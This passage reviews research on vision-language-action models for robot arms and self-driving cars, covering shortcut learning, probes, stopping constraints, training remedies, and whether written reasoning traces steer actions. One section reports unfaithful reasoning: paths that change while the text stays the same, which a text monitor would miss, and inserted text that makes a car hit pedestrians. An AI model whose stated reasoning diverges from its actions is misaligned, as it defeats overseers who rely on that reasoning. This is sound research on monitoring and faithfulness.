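PSG helps most where objects have moved, as expected from its design. CAG does about as well as PSG on new requests in LIBERO-CF. Both parts of PSG contribute. In 200 episodes with moved objects, the unmodified model completed 33 tasks. Amplifying the image route alone raised this to 52, suppressing the direct route alone raised it to 58, and doing both raised it to 84.

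Two features of the evaluation may have inflated the 40.8% figure. In half of the Object tasks, the swap puts the object at the other training position, where habit can lead to success. In the remaining tasks, success still rose from 8.8% to 25.2%. Some test episodes also overlapped with those used to choose *a* and *b*. On test episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with the episodes used for that choice, success still rose from 13.9% to 28.2%.

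PSG can only amplify grounding that the model already has. With PSG, the arm reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 episodes, up from 0. For the BBQ sauce, whose name does not draw the model's attention to the object, PSG did not increase the number of successful reaches. With the same correction, π0 reached the object in only 6 of 500 episodes and never completed a task.

PSG helps less when the object has moved farther. In an additional test with the Object suite's groceries, when the object had moved 20 to 30 centimetres, the arm reached it in 67 of 143 episodes with PSG, up from 16 without it. Beyond 30 centimetres, the arm reached it in only 17 of 246, up from none. A weak visual signal explains part of this. In the Goal suite, when Zhang and colleagues replaced *v*_g with a push towards the object's true position, the arm reached objects beyond 30 centimetres in 81% of episodes, compared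 with 50% with PSG. But task success was still only 18%. At these distances, the arm often fails even after it has reached the right object, so better use of the image would not be enough.

PSG also makes each prediction take about one and a half times as long. Zhang and colleagues tested it only in LIBERO's simulated scenes with one robot arm, so its value on a real robot is unknown.

### An obstacle that Alpamayo-1.5 registers

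Alpamayo-1.5 often planned to drive into a stationary obstacle. To test whether the model's visual activations encoded the obstacle, Cercola and colleagues trained a linear probe on those activations to distinguish paired CARLA scenes with and without an obstacle. The probe achieved an AUC of 0.998, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen scene with an obstacle above a randomly chosen empty one 99.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet when the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres ahead, the model's plans entered the space it occupied in every scene, even though a safe stop was possible at 12 metres.

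Cercola and colleagues tested which inputs the plan depends on by removing one at a time on 120 ordinary recordings. Removing the ego history shifted the plan along the road about ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. On another 120 recordings with unusual events such as roadworks, it shifted the plan about twelve times as far. The cameras had relatively more influence on the car's sideways motion, so the model evidently uses them to steer.

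The ratio of ten overstates the fault, because a planner ought to depend heavily on the car's speed. Without ego history it has to guess the speed, and an error of 5 metres per second shifts the end of a 6.4-second plan by 32 metres. On a clear road, the images may show nothing to slow down for, so blanking them should change little. The paired scenes are better evidence, because they contain an obstacle that the planner should respond to.

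A similar caution applies to Cercola and colleagues' result. In recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object, but those scenes did not require the car to brake.

### Adding a stopping constraint

Cercola and colleagues next tested whether the motion generator can produce a safe stop. They left the model's weights alone and added a correction to each step of flow matching:

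*x*(next) = *x* + Δ*t*·*v* − *η*·∇*E*

Here *x* is the partly formed trajectory, *v* the velocity the model predicts, Δ*t* the step size and *η* the strength of the correction. The "stopping energy" *E* is a penalty that grows with the square of how far the plan overshoots a safe stopping point. Its gradient ∇*E* points towards a higher penalty, so subtracting it shortens the plan. Smaller terms penalize speeding up, reversing and jerky motion.

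The distance to the stopping point is the distance to the obstacle's centre minus three lengths: half the obstacle's length, the distance from the car's reference point to its front bumper, and a safety buffer. For example, if the centre is 20 metres away and these lengths are 2, 4 and 2 metres, the car should stop after 12 metres. A plan that covers 60 metres overshoots by 48, and each step of flow matching pulls it back towards the stopping point.

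When given the obstacle's exact position and size, the correction reduced the share of plans that entered its space from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining cases were at 8 metres. At six new sites, the share fell from 65.0% to 6.0%. In closed loop, collisions with the stopped lead car fell from 13 to none in the 24 scenes that required braking. The median gap to the lead car was 18 metres, so the planner's car stopped much earlier than it had to. The calculation adds 3.8 milliseconds to a planning step of 2.3 seconds.

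Cercola and colleagues conclude that the generator could already brake and only lacked a strong enough signal from the hazard. The correction is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it acts directly on the trajectory, and a strong enough correction could shorten almost any plan. The uncorrected model provides more direct evidence, since it already braked hard, though too late, in most of its plans for an obstacle 8 metres ahead.

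They also argue that choosing the best of the model's six sampled plans would not have been enough, because all six entered the obstacle's space in 21.5% of the real scenes. This result is hard to reconcile with their figure of 2.5% for individual plans in the recorded scenes, unless the two figures come from different camera inputs.

### Taking the constraint from the model's own activations

A car in traffic has no exact measurements of every obstacle, so Cercola and colleagues trained small readouts to estimate from Alpamayo-1.5's visual activations whether an obstacle was present and how far away it was. The first version used overall statistics of all the front-camera tokens, such as their average. It reduced intrusions at the new CARLA sites from 65.0% to 28.6%, and adding a telephoto camera lowered them to 18.5%. A readout that used only the front camera but kept track of each token's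 position in the image lowered them to 11.7%, fairly close to the 6.0% achieved with exact measurements. None of these versions shortened the plans on matching empty roads at the new sites.

So the activations contain a usable estimate of distance, although extracting it took labelled examples and additional training. The near-perfect AUC did not guarantee this, because a classifier can detect an obstacle without locating it precisely enough to choose a stopping point. The first readout tended to place nearby obstacles too far away.

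The readouts, trained on CARLA's computer-generated scenes, could not separate hazards from harmless scenes in NuRec, another simulator, which reconstructs real drives. After Cercola and colleagues retrained them on NuRec images, detection and distance estimates improved. But the readouts were still better at telling a vehicle from an empty road than at telling a stopped vehicle from a moving one.

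This limits what we can conclude from the 0.998. In the CARLA pairs, the classifier only had to detect that something was there. When a lead car stops, the model has to register that it is no longer moving, and it is unclear how well Alpamayo-1.5's activations represent that. In Theodoridis and colleagues' edited recordings, only a third of the model's reasoning traces described an inserted stationary car as stationary, which suggests the same weakness. The evidence for an override in the strict sense is therefore strong for the CARLA obstacles, but the collisions with stopped lead cars may be partly failures of perception. An automatic correction would also need to tell stopped vehicles from moving ones, because if it responded to every vehicle ahead, it would make the car brake behind traffic that is moving normally.

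## Tests of whether written reasoning steers the action

Alpamayo and some other VLAs write a reasoning trace before they act. If a car's trace reads "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and the car then slows down, the trace looks like proof that the model used its camera images. If traces do steer actions, engineers could find faults by reading them, and a person could correct a robot by rewriting one.

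A written trace shows that the model acted on what it observed only if the text depends on the scene and the action depends on the text. A match between text and action doesn't show that the action depends on the text, because the model could produce each of them separately from the same image. Researchers therefore replace the trace, keep every other input the same and check whether the action changes. Training ablations test whether learning to write traces improves performance. Song and colleagues found that models trained to write traces drove no better than models trained without them, which leaves open whether a model that writes a trace uses it.

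### Edited traces in four driving models

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu and colleagues had four driving VLAs write reasoning traces, then had each model plan again from an edited trace. They tested Alpamayo-1.5, Alpamayo-R1, AutoVLA and ORION. AutoVLA outputs its path as tokens after the text, while ORION's path generator receives a planning token instead of the text.

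Some edits removed the content by deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. Others changed the decision by having a language model rewrite it (turning a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right, for example), negating it with a fixed template, or replacing it with a decision from another scene.

A model may also react to new wording that means the same thing. Manalu and colleagues therefore paraphrased each trace and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

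effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between two planned paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect is 0.6 metres. To put the models on a common scale, they divided this effect by how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras, which was 3.28 metres for Alpamayo-1.5. The table gives the resulting percentages for 349 events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV recordings and 799 nuScenes scenes from DriveLM.

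| Model and recordings | Deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
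| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |

Alpamayo-1.5 responded mainly to the content of its reasoning trace. Its strongest response was 19.46% of the camera effect, or 0.64 metres averaged over the path. Deleting the trace had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, so the model can plan much the same path without one. A wrong trace, however, shifts that path. AutoVLA reacted more to a missing trace than to one with the wrong decision. For ORION, a rewritten decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

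Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. The comparison between edits supports this well for AutoVLA and ORION, but the 19.46% is harder to interpret. "Nudge left" doesn't specify the car's speed or the curve of the road, so the path should depend much more on the cameras even if the text settles the decision. Blank images are also unfamiliar, which probably inflates the effect used as the scale. And a model that gives little weight to text contradicting its cameras may be behaving sensibly. (Cercola and colleagues likewise found that swapping Alpamayo-1.5's traces had only a small effect on its braking.)

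### Agreement between the text and the path

Manalu and colleagues also took scenes in which the unedited trace stated a move to the left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched the stated direction in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both about chance. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV.

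The Alpamayo figures may be low partly because they are measured at the end of the path. By then, a car that nudged left around a parked lorry may have returned to the middle of its lane, or the road may have curved to the right. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 PhysicalAI-AV recordings and found that its nudges always matched its text. They give a numerical criterion for turns but not for nudges, so it is unclear how strict the nudge check was.

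Speed matched the reasoning trace less often. When Alpamayo-R1's trace called for a stop, 37.9% of the paths failed Mayumu and colleagues' test, which required a final speed below 0.5 metres per second. Some of those paths may still have braked, since a car that starts at 15 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second each second is still moving at 2.2 metres per second after 6.4 seconds.

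The high agreement between AutoVLA's text and its path isn't evidence that the text steers the car. The edits showed that the content of the text matters little, and the driving instruction that AutoVLA also receives, such as to turn left, could determine both the text and the path.

*VLADriveBench* documents a clearer case in which written reasoning agrees with the action but its meaning does not steer it. In CARLA, ORION's speed was consistent with its text along 74% to 100% of the road, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. Nguyen and colleagues then took a trace that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. On average, it shortened the distance planned for the next three seconds by 0.437 metres. This effect did not come from the trace's meaning, since the same words in random order shortened the distance by 0.429 metres,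 and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.846 metres.

### Whether the text depends on the scene

To test the other link, from images to reasoning, Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to erase the object named in a reasoning trace as the reason for the action, along with its shadows and reflections. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA, and discarded edits that left visible remnants of the object. When the models ran again on the edited images, their reasoning no longer treated the erased object as present. This is good evidence that the objects in the text come from the images and not from a language prior about what streets usually contain.

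The planned path did not always change when the written reasoning did. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the erasure, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but it planned almost the same path. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

Mayumu and colleagues compared Alpamayo-R1's traces with the labelled objects in each recording to find objects the model overlooked, which erasing named objects can't reveal. The traces named something absent in 8.9% of 282 runs and left out a pedestrian in 33.3%. Many of those pedestrians may not have mattered, because the count included anyone within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side.

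Their overall fidelity figure of 42.5% has a similar weakness. Half of it comes from a score that divides the number of relevant objects the trace names by the number of objects that are either named or relevant. If four objects are relevant and the trace names only one of them, it scores 25%. But Alpamayo's trace is a single sentence that gives the reason for a decision, so even a good trace will seldom list every nearby object.

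Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera's images and covered part of them. In 14.3% of 265 runs, the path changed while the text stayed the same, so a person monitoring the text would not have noticed the change. Chance may account for part of this result. In 88 of the 100 recordings, the text varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, and the path may vary too.

### Causal questions in CausalDriveBench

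A trace can mention a real object that doesn't affect what the car does. *CausalDriveBench* tests whether models can tell which objects matter. Chembu and colleagues labelled objects in 850 nuScenes scenes as affecting the car now, able to affect it within moments, or irrelevant. At a junction, these might be a green light, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and a van parked at the roadside, respectively. They used the labels to produce 7,285 questions, some about what the car would have done if the light had been red.

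They tested 13 models. The best, Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. They class it as a general-purpose VLM, although its training included an extra stage on reasoning about the physical world. Alpamayo-1.5, which Chembu and colleagues treat as having the same backbone, scored 36.9%. A score that far below guessing suggests that the model kept giving the same answer or answered in the wrong format, which the benchmark counts as an error. The score is therefore a poor measure of what Alpamayo-1.5 understands about a scene.

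Accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with the error in the models' planned paths (r = −0.1). Chembu and colleagues infer that language and planning are decoupled. But with 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. The comparison is also between models, some of which write coordinates as text and would plan badly however well they understood the scene. It is weak evidence of whether the text steers the path within any one model.

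Another part of the benchmark tests that more directly by describing a change to the scene in the prompt and having the model plan a path for the changed scene. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and Alpamayo-1.5's in 34.0%. Only 16.8% of Alpamayo-1.5's paths changed clearly in the right direction. However, the cameras still showed the original scene, and a model trained to drive from camera images may never have learned to plan for a scene described only in the prompt.

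In a scene where the car accelerates through a green light, Chembu and colleagues also replaced the models' own traces with five that called for incompatible behaviour, including one about an approaching pedestrian. Alpamayo-1.5 planned nearly identical paths with all five when it had images or ego history. OpenREAD, another driving VLA, did the same when it had images. They tested only four models on one scene, which they describe as representative. The averages from Manalu and colleagues' 349 events show that Alpamayo-1.5 does respond to contradictory text in at least some other scenes.

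### Models whose text changes what they do

Even a modest response to text can have large consequences in closed loop. On an empty CARLA road, Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead into Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning. In single plans, this shortened the distance the model planned to travel over the next two seconds by 0.39 metres. When they kept inserting the text while the model drove, the reductions accumulated, and after 5.9 seconds the car was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. Reinserting the model's own text the same way left its plans unchanged, so the insertion itself was not the cause.

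Nguyen and colleagues also placed obstacles in the road and inserted text that described the road as clear. The car then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre in three of four, but it always stopped for a car that blocked the lane. Without the inserted text, it stopped in every trial. The text therefore outweighed the images when the obstacle was less visually prominent. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained on real roads, and they expect the text to matter less when the images resemble its training data, so they treat the size of these effects as an upper limit.

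*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, by Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), provides the best evidence from a robot arm. They tested DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new reasoning trace before every ten actions, on LIBERO's Goal suite, where only the instruction identifies the task. When they put the wrong object in the instruction, changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", success fell from 97.3% to 11.5%. They then kept the wrong instruction but supplied the trace the model would have written for the right one, and success rose to 59.3%.

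All ten tasks improved. Nothing else in the input identified the original goal, so the content of the trace must have changed the actions. The trace only partly made up for the wrong instruction, and the remaining gap of 38 points was much larger than the 5 to 15 points Trinh and colleagues had predicted. With a correct instruction and the wrong objects in the trace, success was 76.5%.

As the redundancy argument predicts, the trace mattered less where the scene also identified the task. In an earlier run, wrong objects in the trace lowered success by 19.3 points on Goal but by 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three suites.

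The trace may also work more as a label than as reasoning. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the experiment, which found that the actions depended on the objects named in the trace but not on the order of its steps, its spatial terms or the coherence of its words. An object's name in the trace could therefore send the arm to a remembered place, as a name in the instruction does for π0. Trinh and colleagues did not move any objects, so their result shows that the trace can steer the arm, but not that the arm goes to the object's position in the camera images.

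### Why the results differ

Models differ in how they use the text to produce motion. DeepThinkVLA generates its actions from a sequence that contains the reasoning trace, and *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that a wrong trace strongly changes the decision in such designs. ORION's path generator receives only a planning token, which may explain why scrambled words affect it as much as a coherent sentence does. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because AutoVLA also generates its path from a sequence that contains its text, yet the content of that text has little effect.

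Training probably matters as well. In recorded driving, a correct trace mostly restates what the images and ego history already show, so a model can learn to imitate the driver without using the trace. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) similarly argues that supervised training on written reasoning cannot guarantee that the text will influence the action, so it adds reinforcement learning to connect the two.

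The two Alpamayo versions fit this account. Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5, whose reinforcement learning rewarded agreement between reasoning and action, responded to inserted text three to five times as strongly as Alpamayo-R1. But they also describe Alpamayo-1.5 as having a stronger backbone and more training data, whereas Manalu and colleagues describe the two versions as differing only in the last training stage, reinforcement learning. It is therefore uncertain how much the reward contributed.

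The tests also differ in what other information competes with the text. When the instruction was wrong on LIBERO's Goal suite, the trace was the only source of the right goal. A driving model usually has images and ego history that favour a particular path regardless of the text. The results for Alpamayo-1.5 also conflict less than they appear to, because Manalu and colleagues scored single plans, whereas the 20-metre difference accumulated over many plans.

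### Attempts to make the reasoning faithful

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's driving without improving its written reasoning. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had a person compare, on 200 samples, Alpamayo's reasoning traces from before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned a more accurate path even when its trace was unchanged or worse.

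They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge whether the parts of a model's output fit together. It checks the scene description against the images, the justification against the description, and the decision against the justification. It also checks the path against both the decision and the justification. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the planner's reward during reinforcement learning was

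reward = −(path error) + Σ log *c*

where *c* is the critic's estimate of the probability that a pair is consistent. A pair with *c* = 0.9 costs the planner about 0.1, while a pair with *c* = 0.01 costs 4.6, so a single obvious contradiction is expensive.

The table shows the results on about 20,000 recordings from Germany for planners that all started from the same supervised model.

| Reward during reinforcement learning | Consistent outputs | Average path error |
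|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Path error only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Match with reference reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio gave the most consistent outputs, with slightly lower accuracy. Two other rewards meant to link the reasoning to the path did no better than a reward based on path error alone, with 25.0% and 43.9% of outputs consistent. The comparison may favour Pinocchio somewhat, because Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final outputs.

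Foutter and colleagues also added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to the images of 66 scenes. The path was an appropriate response to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes with Pinocchio, 24.2% with path error only and 15.4% with Alpamayo-1.5. But both the reasoning and the path were appropriate in only 7.6% of scenes with Pinocchio, 4.5% with path error only and 4.6% with Alpamayo-1.5. These percentages represent five scenes for Pinocchio and three for each of the others, which is too few to support the reported 1.6-fold improvement.

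Consistency also doesn't prove that the text steers the car, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A model can write a coherent account and compute its path by another route. Their ideal of a faithful model is

p(*a*, *z* | *o*) = p(*z*₁ | *o*) · p(*z*₂ | *z*₁) · p(*z*₃ | *z*₂) · p(*a* | *z*₃)

where *o* is the observation, *a* the path, and *z*₁ to *z*₃ the description, justification and decision. The images can then influence the path only through the text. A car could hardly meet this standard in practice, because a decision such as "yield" doesn't contain the exact distance to a cyclist or the shape of the road.

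Other remedies operate while the model runs. *Do What You Say* (2025) proposes checking a robot's actions against its written plan, which helps only if the plan is right. The system in *When Reasoning Helps Action* predicts from a partly written trace whether the reasoning will be correct and can steer the reasoning before the model acts, which helps only if the actions depend on the text. Mayumu and colleagues propose a second, smaller VLM as a monitor, with formal safety rules as a fallback, but they have not tested it.

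Making the action depend more on the text also lets errors in the text affect the action, as the collisions with pedestrians in CARLA showed. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* reports that adding a written trace can make stronger VLAs worse, and raises the question of whether a model could keep its explanations without letting its actions depend on them. Errors in the explanations could not then affect the driving, but the explanations, even when correct, would not be evidence of why the car braked.

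## Changes to training that make models use the scene

If uniform demonstrations cause the shortcuts, training on more varied ones should weaken them, and if robot training damages visual grounding, protecting the VLM should help. Each change to training therefore also tests a proposed cause, as long as the models being compared differ only in that change. Many published comparisons are between models that also differ in other ways.

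### Demonstrations that break the redundancy

A policy can use the word "butter" to decide where to reach only because the butter is always in the same place. Chen and colleagues remove that possibility with a method they call Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT). They add demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different motion, so that each training pair has the form

(*l*, *s*, *s*′, *a*, *a*′).

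Here *l* is the instruction, *s* and *s*′ are two scenes, and *a* and *a*′ are the right actions in them. For LIBERO, they made the second scene by mirroring the first or shifting its objects. They transformed the hand's path in the same way, replayed it in the simulator and kept the replays that completed the task, so they didn't have to record new demonstrations.

The first attempt on the Object suite mirrored the scenes front to back, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The mirroring changed the required motion but left the most prominent landmarks in similar parts of the image, so the instruction no longer determined the motion and the policy had no clear visual cue to use instead. Mirroring left to right, or adding a shift, solved the problem.

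ECT also always puts both halves of a pair in the same training batch, which random sampling seldom does, and adds up their ordinary imitation errors. Every update then includes a choice that can't be made from the instruction alone. The table shows π0.5's success rates after objects swapped positions, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data and method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
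|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7% | 38.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| With altered scenes, sampled at random | 72.1% | 71.1% | 51.8% | 29.5% |
| With altered scenes, sampled in pairs | 74.4% | 70.8% | 55.5% | 34.7% |

All three versions had the same batch size, trainable parts and number of training steps, so most of the gain must come from the data. This is the most direct evidence that redundant demonstrations cause the instruction shortcut.

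The improvement was also limited to what the new data varied. In the Spatial suite, the altered scenes moved the destinations, but every instruction was still about the bowl. When Chen and colleagues asked for a new destination, the original model still put the bowl at the old one in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 3 of 30 for the ECT model. When they named a different object, both models still picked up the bowl. On LIBERO-PRO's new tasks, average success rose only from 21% to 28%.

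GR00T-N1.7 benefited less. Its best version trained with the altered scenes succeeded in 7.0% to 38.2% of episodes with swapped objects, depending on the suite, compared with 0.0% to 2.2% for the official model. This comparison is less controlled because Chen and colleagues did not retrain the official model under matching conditions.

ECT changes the scene and keeps the instruction, while CAST, an earlier method that Chen and colleagues contrast with theirs, changes the instruction and the action within the same scene. They should therefore counter different shortcuts. Suppose a single scene supports ten equally common tasks and nothing in it ever moves. A policy that ignores the instruction picks the right motion 10% of the time, but one that goes to a memorized location for each instruction is always right. Adding more instructions for the same scene would not change the second policy's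 accuracy, but adding a mirrored copy of every demonstration would cut it to 50%.

SimLingo's developers likewise kept the road scene the same and varied the instruction and the action. Yet in You and colleagues' CARLA tests, it hardly ever completed both of two opposite instructions. This is weak evidence against the training method because most of those tests used maps built for the benchmark, strict success was rare for every system, and You and colleagues had no comparison version of SimLingo trained without the alternative instruction-action pairs.

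An equivalent remedy for the ego-history shortcut would be to train on pairs of road scenes with the same recent speed, where only one scene requires braking. Cercola and colleagues used CARLA scenes of this form to test Alpamayo-1.5 and to train small readouts, but they did not retrain the model on them.

### Rewarding information about the instruction

Lian and colleagues try to weaken the scene shortcut without collecting new demonstrations. Their method, LangForce, adds 64 trainable tokens, called latent action queries, to a VLM and passes only the queries' activations to the action expert. Each token in this VLM can draw only on the tokens before it, so the position of the queries determines what information they can contain.

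During training, the model processes every demonstration twice. The vision-only branch orders its input as image, queries, instruction. The queries cannot draw on the instruction, so the action expert learns which motions are likely in such a scene regardless of the instruction. Lian and colleagues prevent this branch's motion error from changing the VLM, so that the VLM does not learn the shortcut too. The language-conditioned branch orders its input as image, instruction, queries, and learns the motion that fits both the image and the instruction.

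A third term rewards queries that help to identify the instruction:

*R* = log p(*l* | image, queries) − log p(*l* | image)

The VLM supplies both probabilities by predicting the words of the instruction. If the image alone gives the right instruction a probability of 0.1 and the queries raise it to 0.9, the reward is log 9, or about 2.2. Training treats the second probability as fixed, because the model could otherwise earn a reward by becoming worse at predicting instructions from images. The full training objective minimises

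0.7 · (error with language) + 0.3 · (error with vision only) − 0.1 · *R*.

LangForce adds no delay when the robot acts, because only the language-conditioned branch runs then. Training runs both branches, but they begin with the same image and can share that part of the computation.

If the scene already determines the instruction, both probabilities are 1 and the reward *R* is 0. LangForce can therefore emphasise the ambiguous cases in a dataset but cannot add missing ones. Lian and colleagues describe collecting more ambiguous scenes as the fundamental long-term solution.

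LangForce's implementation also differs from its theory. In the theory, the reward measures how much an action reveals about the instruction, but the implementation replaces the action with the vision-only branch's queries, which the network computes from the image. These queries cannot contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks, although they may make the information it does contain easier to use. LangForce may therefore improve performance for a different reason from the one Lian and colleagues give.

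LangForce improved performance in the paper's own tests. On SimplerEnv, it succeeded in 66.5% of trials, compared with 55.2% for the same design without LangForce and 57.5% with the queries alone. (The paper's discussion of this comparison gives 63.5% instead of 66.5%.) When a real arm had to pick up four kinds of vegetable on request, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the baseline in 71.

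LangForce raised average success on RoboCasa from 47.8% to 52.6%, but it made no gain on the four tasks where instructions mattered most. On those tasks, which start from a plate, LangForce and the baseline both scored 58.5%, while a version trained without instructions scored 42.0%. On six tasks that involve closing a door or drawer, the version without instructions did better than the baseline, and LangForce beat the baseline by 5.4 points. At least some of the improvement may therefore come from better handling of objects.

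Lian and colleagues also measured how well each model predicts the instruction from the image in LIBERO's Goal suite. LangForce's average surprisal was 9.47 nats per token, compared with 8.51 for the baseline, and they interpret the higher figure as healthy uncertainty about the task. But a model that assigned equal probability to the ten possible instructions would have a surprisal of only about 2.3 nats for a whole instruction. Both models are much further from that figure than from each other, so the measurement is weak evidence of which one relies more on the scene.

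### Protecting the VLM and preparing the action expert

If robot training erodes the VLM's visual grounding, one remedy is to prevent the action expert from altering the VLM. Training uses gradients to update each part of a network, and knowledge insulation blocks the gradients that would pass from the action expert into the VLM. π0.5 was trained with knowledge insulation and kept its grounding, while π0 lost it. The two models also had different training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

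Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suspect in *APT* that the damage starts in the action expert. They argue that an expert that starts with random weights and learns from uniform demonstrations will tend towards the scene shortcut and then send harmful gradients to the VLM. They therefore train the expert in two stages. It first learns to predict motions from images alone, while the VLM stays fixed. They then double its number of attention layers, let it use the instruction as well, and continue training on the full data.

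Xu and colleagues counter the scene shortcut in two stages, first training the model without instructions. They reason that each image comes with its own action, whereas hundreds of images share one instruction, so the first stage can teach good motor control from balanced data. Once the expert can move well, the second stage can focus on the effect of the instruction. LangForce also trains on images alone, but it includes a reward meant to keep the policy from relying only on what it learns that way.

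Their experiment in a pick-and-place simulator is useful because it varies insulation and two-stage training separately. Object layouts, camera positions and instructions change at random, so a memorised location would help little. The table shows success rates.

| Version | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
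| Insulation only | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Two stages only | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |
| Both | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |

Insulation alone barely changed success with new objects and lowered success with new containers by 26 points. Two-stage training helped in every column, with or without insulation, so protecting the VLM was neither sufficient nor necessary for improvement in this experiment. The VLM had no other training data, so insulation left it unchanged. In π0.5, the VLM also continued to train on images and text, which could make insulation more useful there.

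Xu and colleagues found that two-stage training also helped two other ways of connecting a VLM to an action expert, although it helped the π-style design least. On a real robot, their model placed new objects in new containers in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 9 of 20 for π0.5, but the two models differ in much more than their training stages.

Lin and colleagues reverse the order and start training without images. They cut existing demonstrations into about 33,000 short movements and describe each one in words, such as moving the hand to the left. A policy learns to produce the movement from the words and the arm's joint state. It learns from complete demonstrations with images either afterward or at the same time. With both kinds of data, average success was 45.0 points higher on real tasks than for a model with no pretraining, but only 3.43 points higher on LIBERO.

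A gain over no pretraining could come from additional practice of any kind, so Lin and colleagues' comparison with models pretrained on ordinary demonstrations is fairer. The models trained on words and movements did better in that comparison too. However, a model can't work out which side the butter is on just from knowing what "left" means, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that finding an object still requires vision.

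Chen and colleagues' results offer weak evidence for protecting the VLM. Their retrained π0.5, whose language model they kept fixed, did better than the official π0.5 when objects swapped positions, even without the altered scenes. It scored 38.3% on the Object suite, compared with 18.2%. But it did worse on new tasks in the Spatial suite, scoring 22.3% compared with 53.0%. The two models also differ in other training settings, so the fixed language model may not have caused either difference.

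Other researchers protect particular abilities instead of blocking gradients. Kachaev and colleagues align the VLA's visual representations with those of a separate vision model during robot training. Hancock and colleagues express actions in ordinary language so that robot data resemble what the VLM has already learned. Either method might help a model like π0, but as π0.5 shows, preserving an ability does not ensure that the model uses it to choose actions.

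Lian and colleagues observed something similar with language. They trained the LangForce baseline with an added objective of predicting the instruction from the image. The model still produced fluent text, but when asked a general question about language models, it told the user to pick up some broccoli. Its success rate on SimplerEnv rose by only 1.7 points. A model with the scene shortcut already predicts instructions from scenes implicitly, so the extra objective may have reinforced the shortcut.

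### Many wordings for one task

Residual Semantic Steering (RSS), which Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, combines retraining with a correction applied while the model runs. For the retraining, a language model rewrites each instruction in several ways, and the policy learns to produce the same action for all of them. With *K* versions *l*₁ to *l*_K, the error is

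*L* = −(1/*K*) · Σ log π(*a* | *o*, *l*_k).

The run-time step amplifies the difference that the instruction makes to the prediction, much as CAG does.

Zhan and colleagues tested retraining and the run-time step separately. On LIBERO Goal instructions with synonyms, distractions and indirect descriptions, retraining raised π0's success rate from 45.1% to 66.8%, while π0.5 scored 75.6% before and after. The run-time step alone raised π0 to 49.3% and π0.5 to 76.4%. π0 apparently treated unfamiliar wordings as unfamiliar tasks, while π0.5 already recognised most of them.

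Another test masks words in the instruction or removes it altogether. RSS raised π0.5's average success across these conditions from 75.9% to 87.0%, but part of that increase is hard to interpret as better use of language. With a blank instruction, success rose from 50.1% to 70.3%. A policy that succeeds without an instruction must be inferring the task from the scene, so relying on the scene shortcut raises this part of the score.

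The run-time step should have had no effect in that condition either. It subtracts the prediction without an instruction from the prediction with one, and the two are the same if the instruction is blank. Some other difference between the trained models probably produced the gain.

### When the cure for one shortcut feeds another

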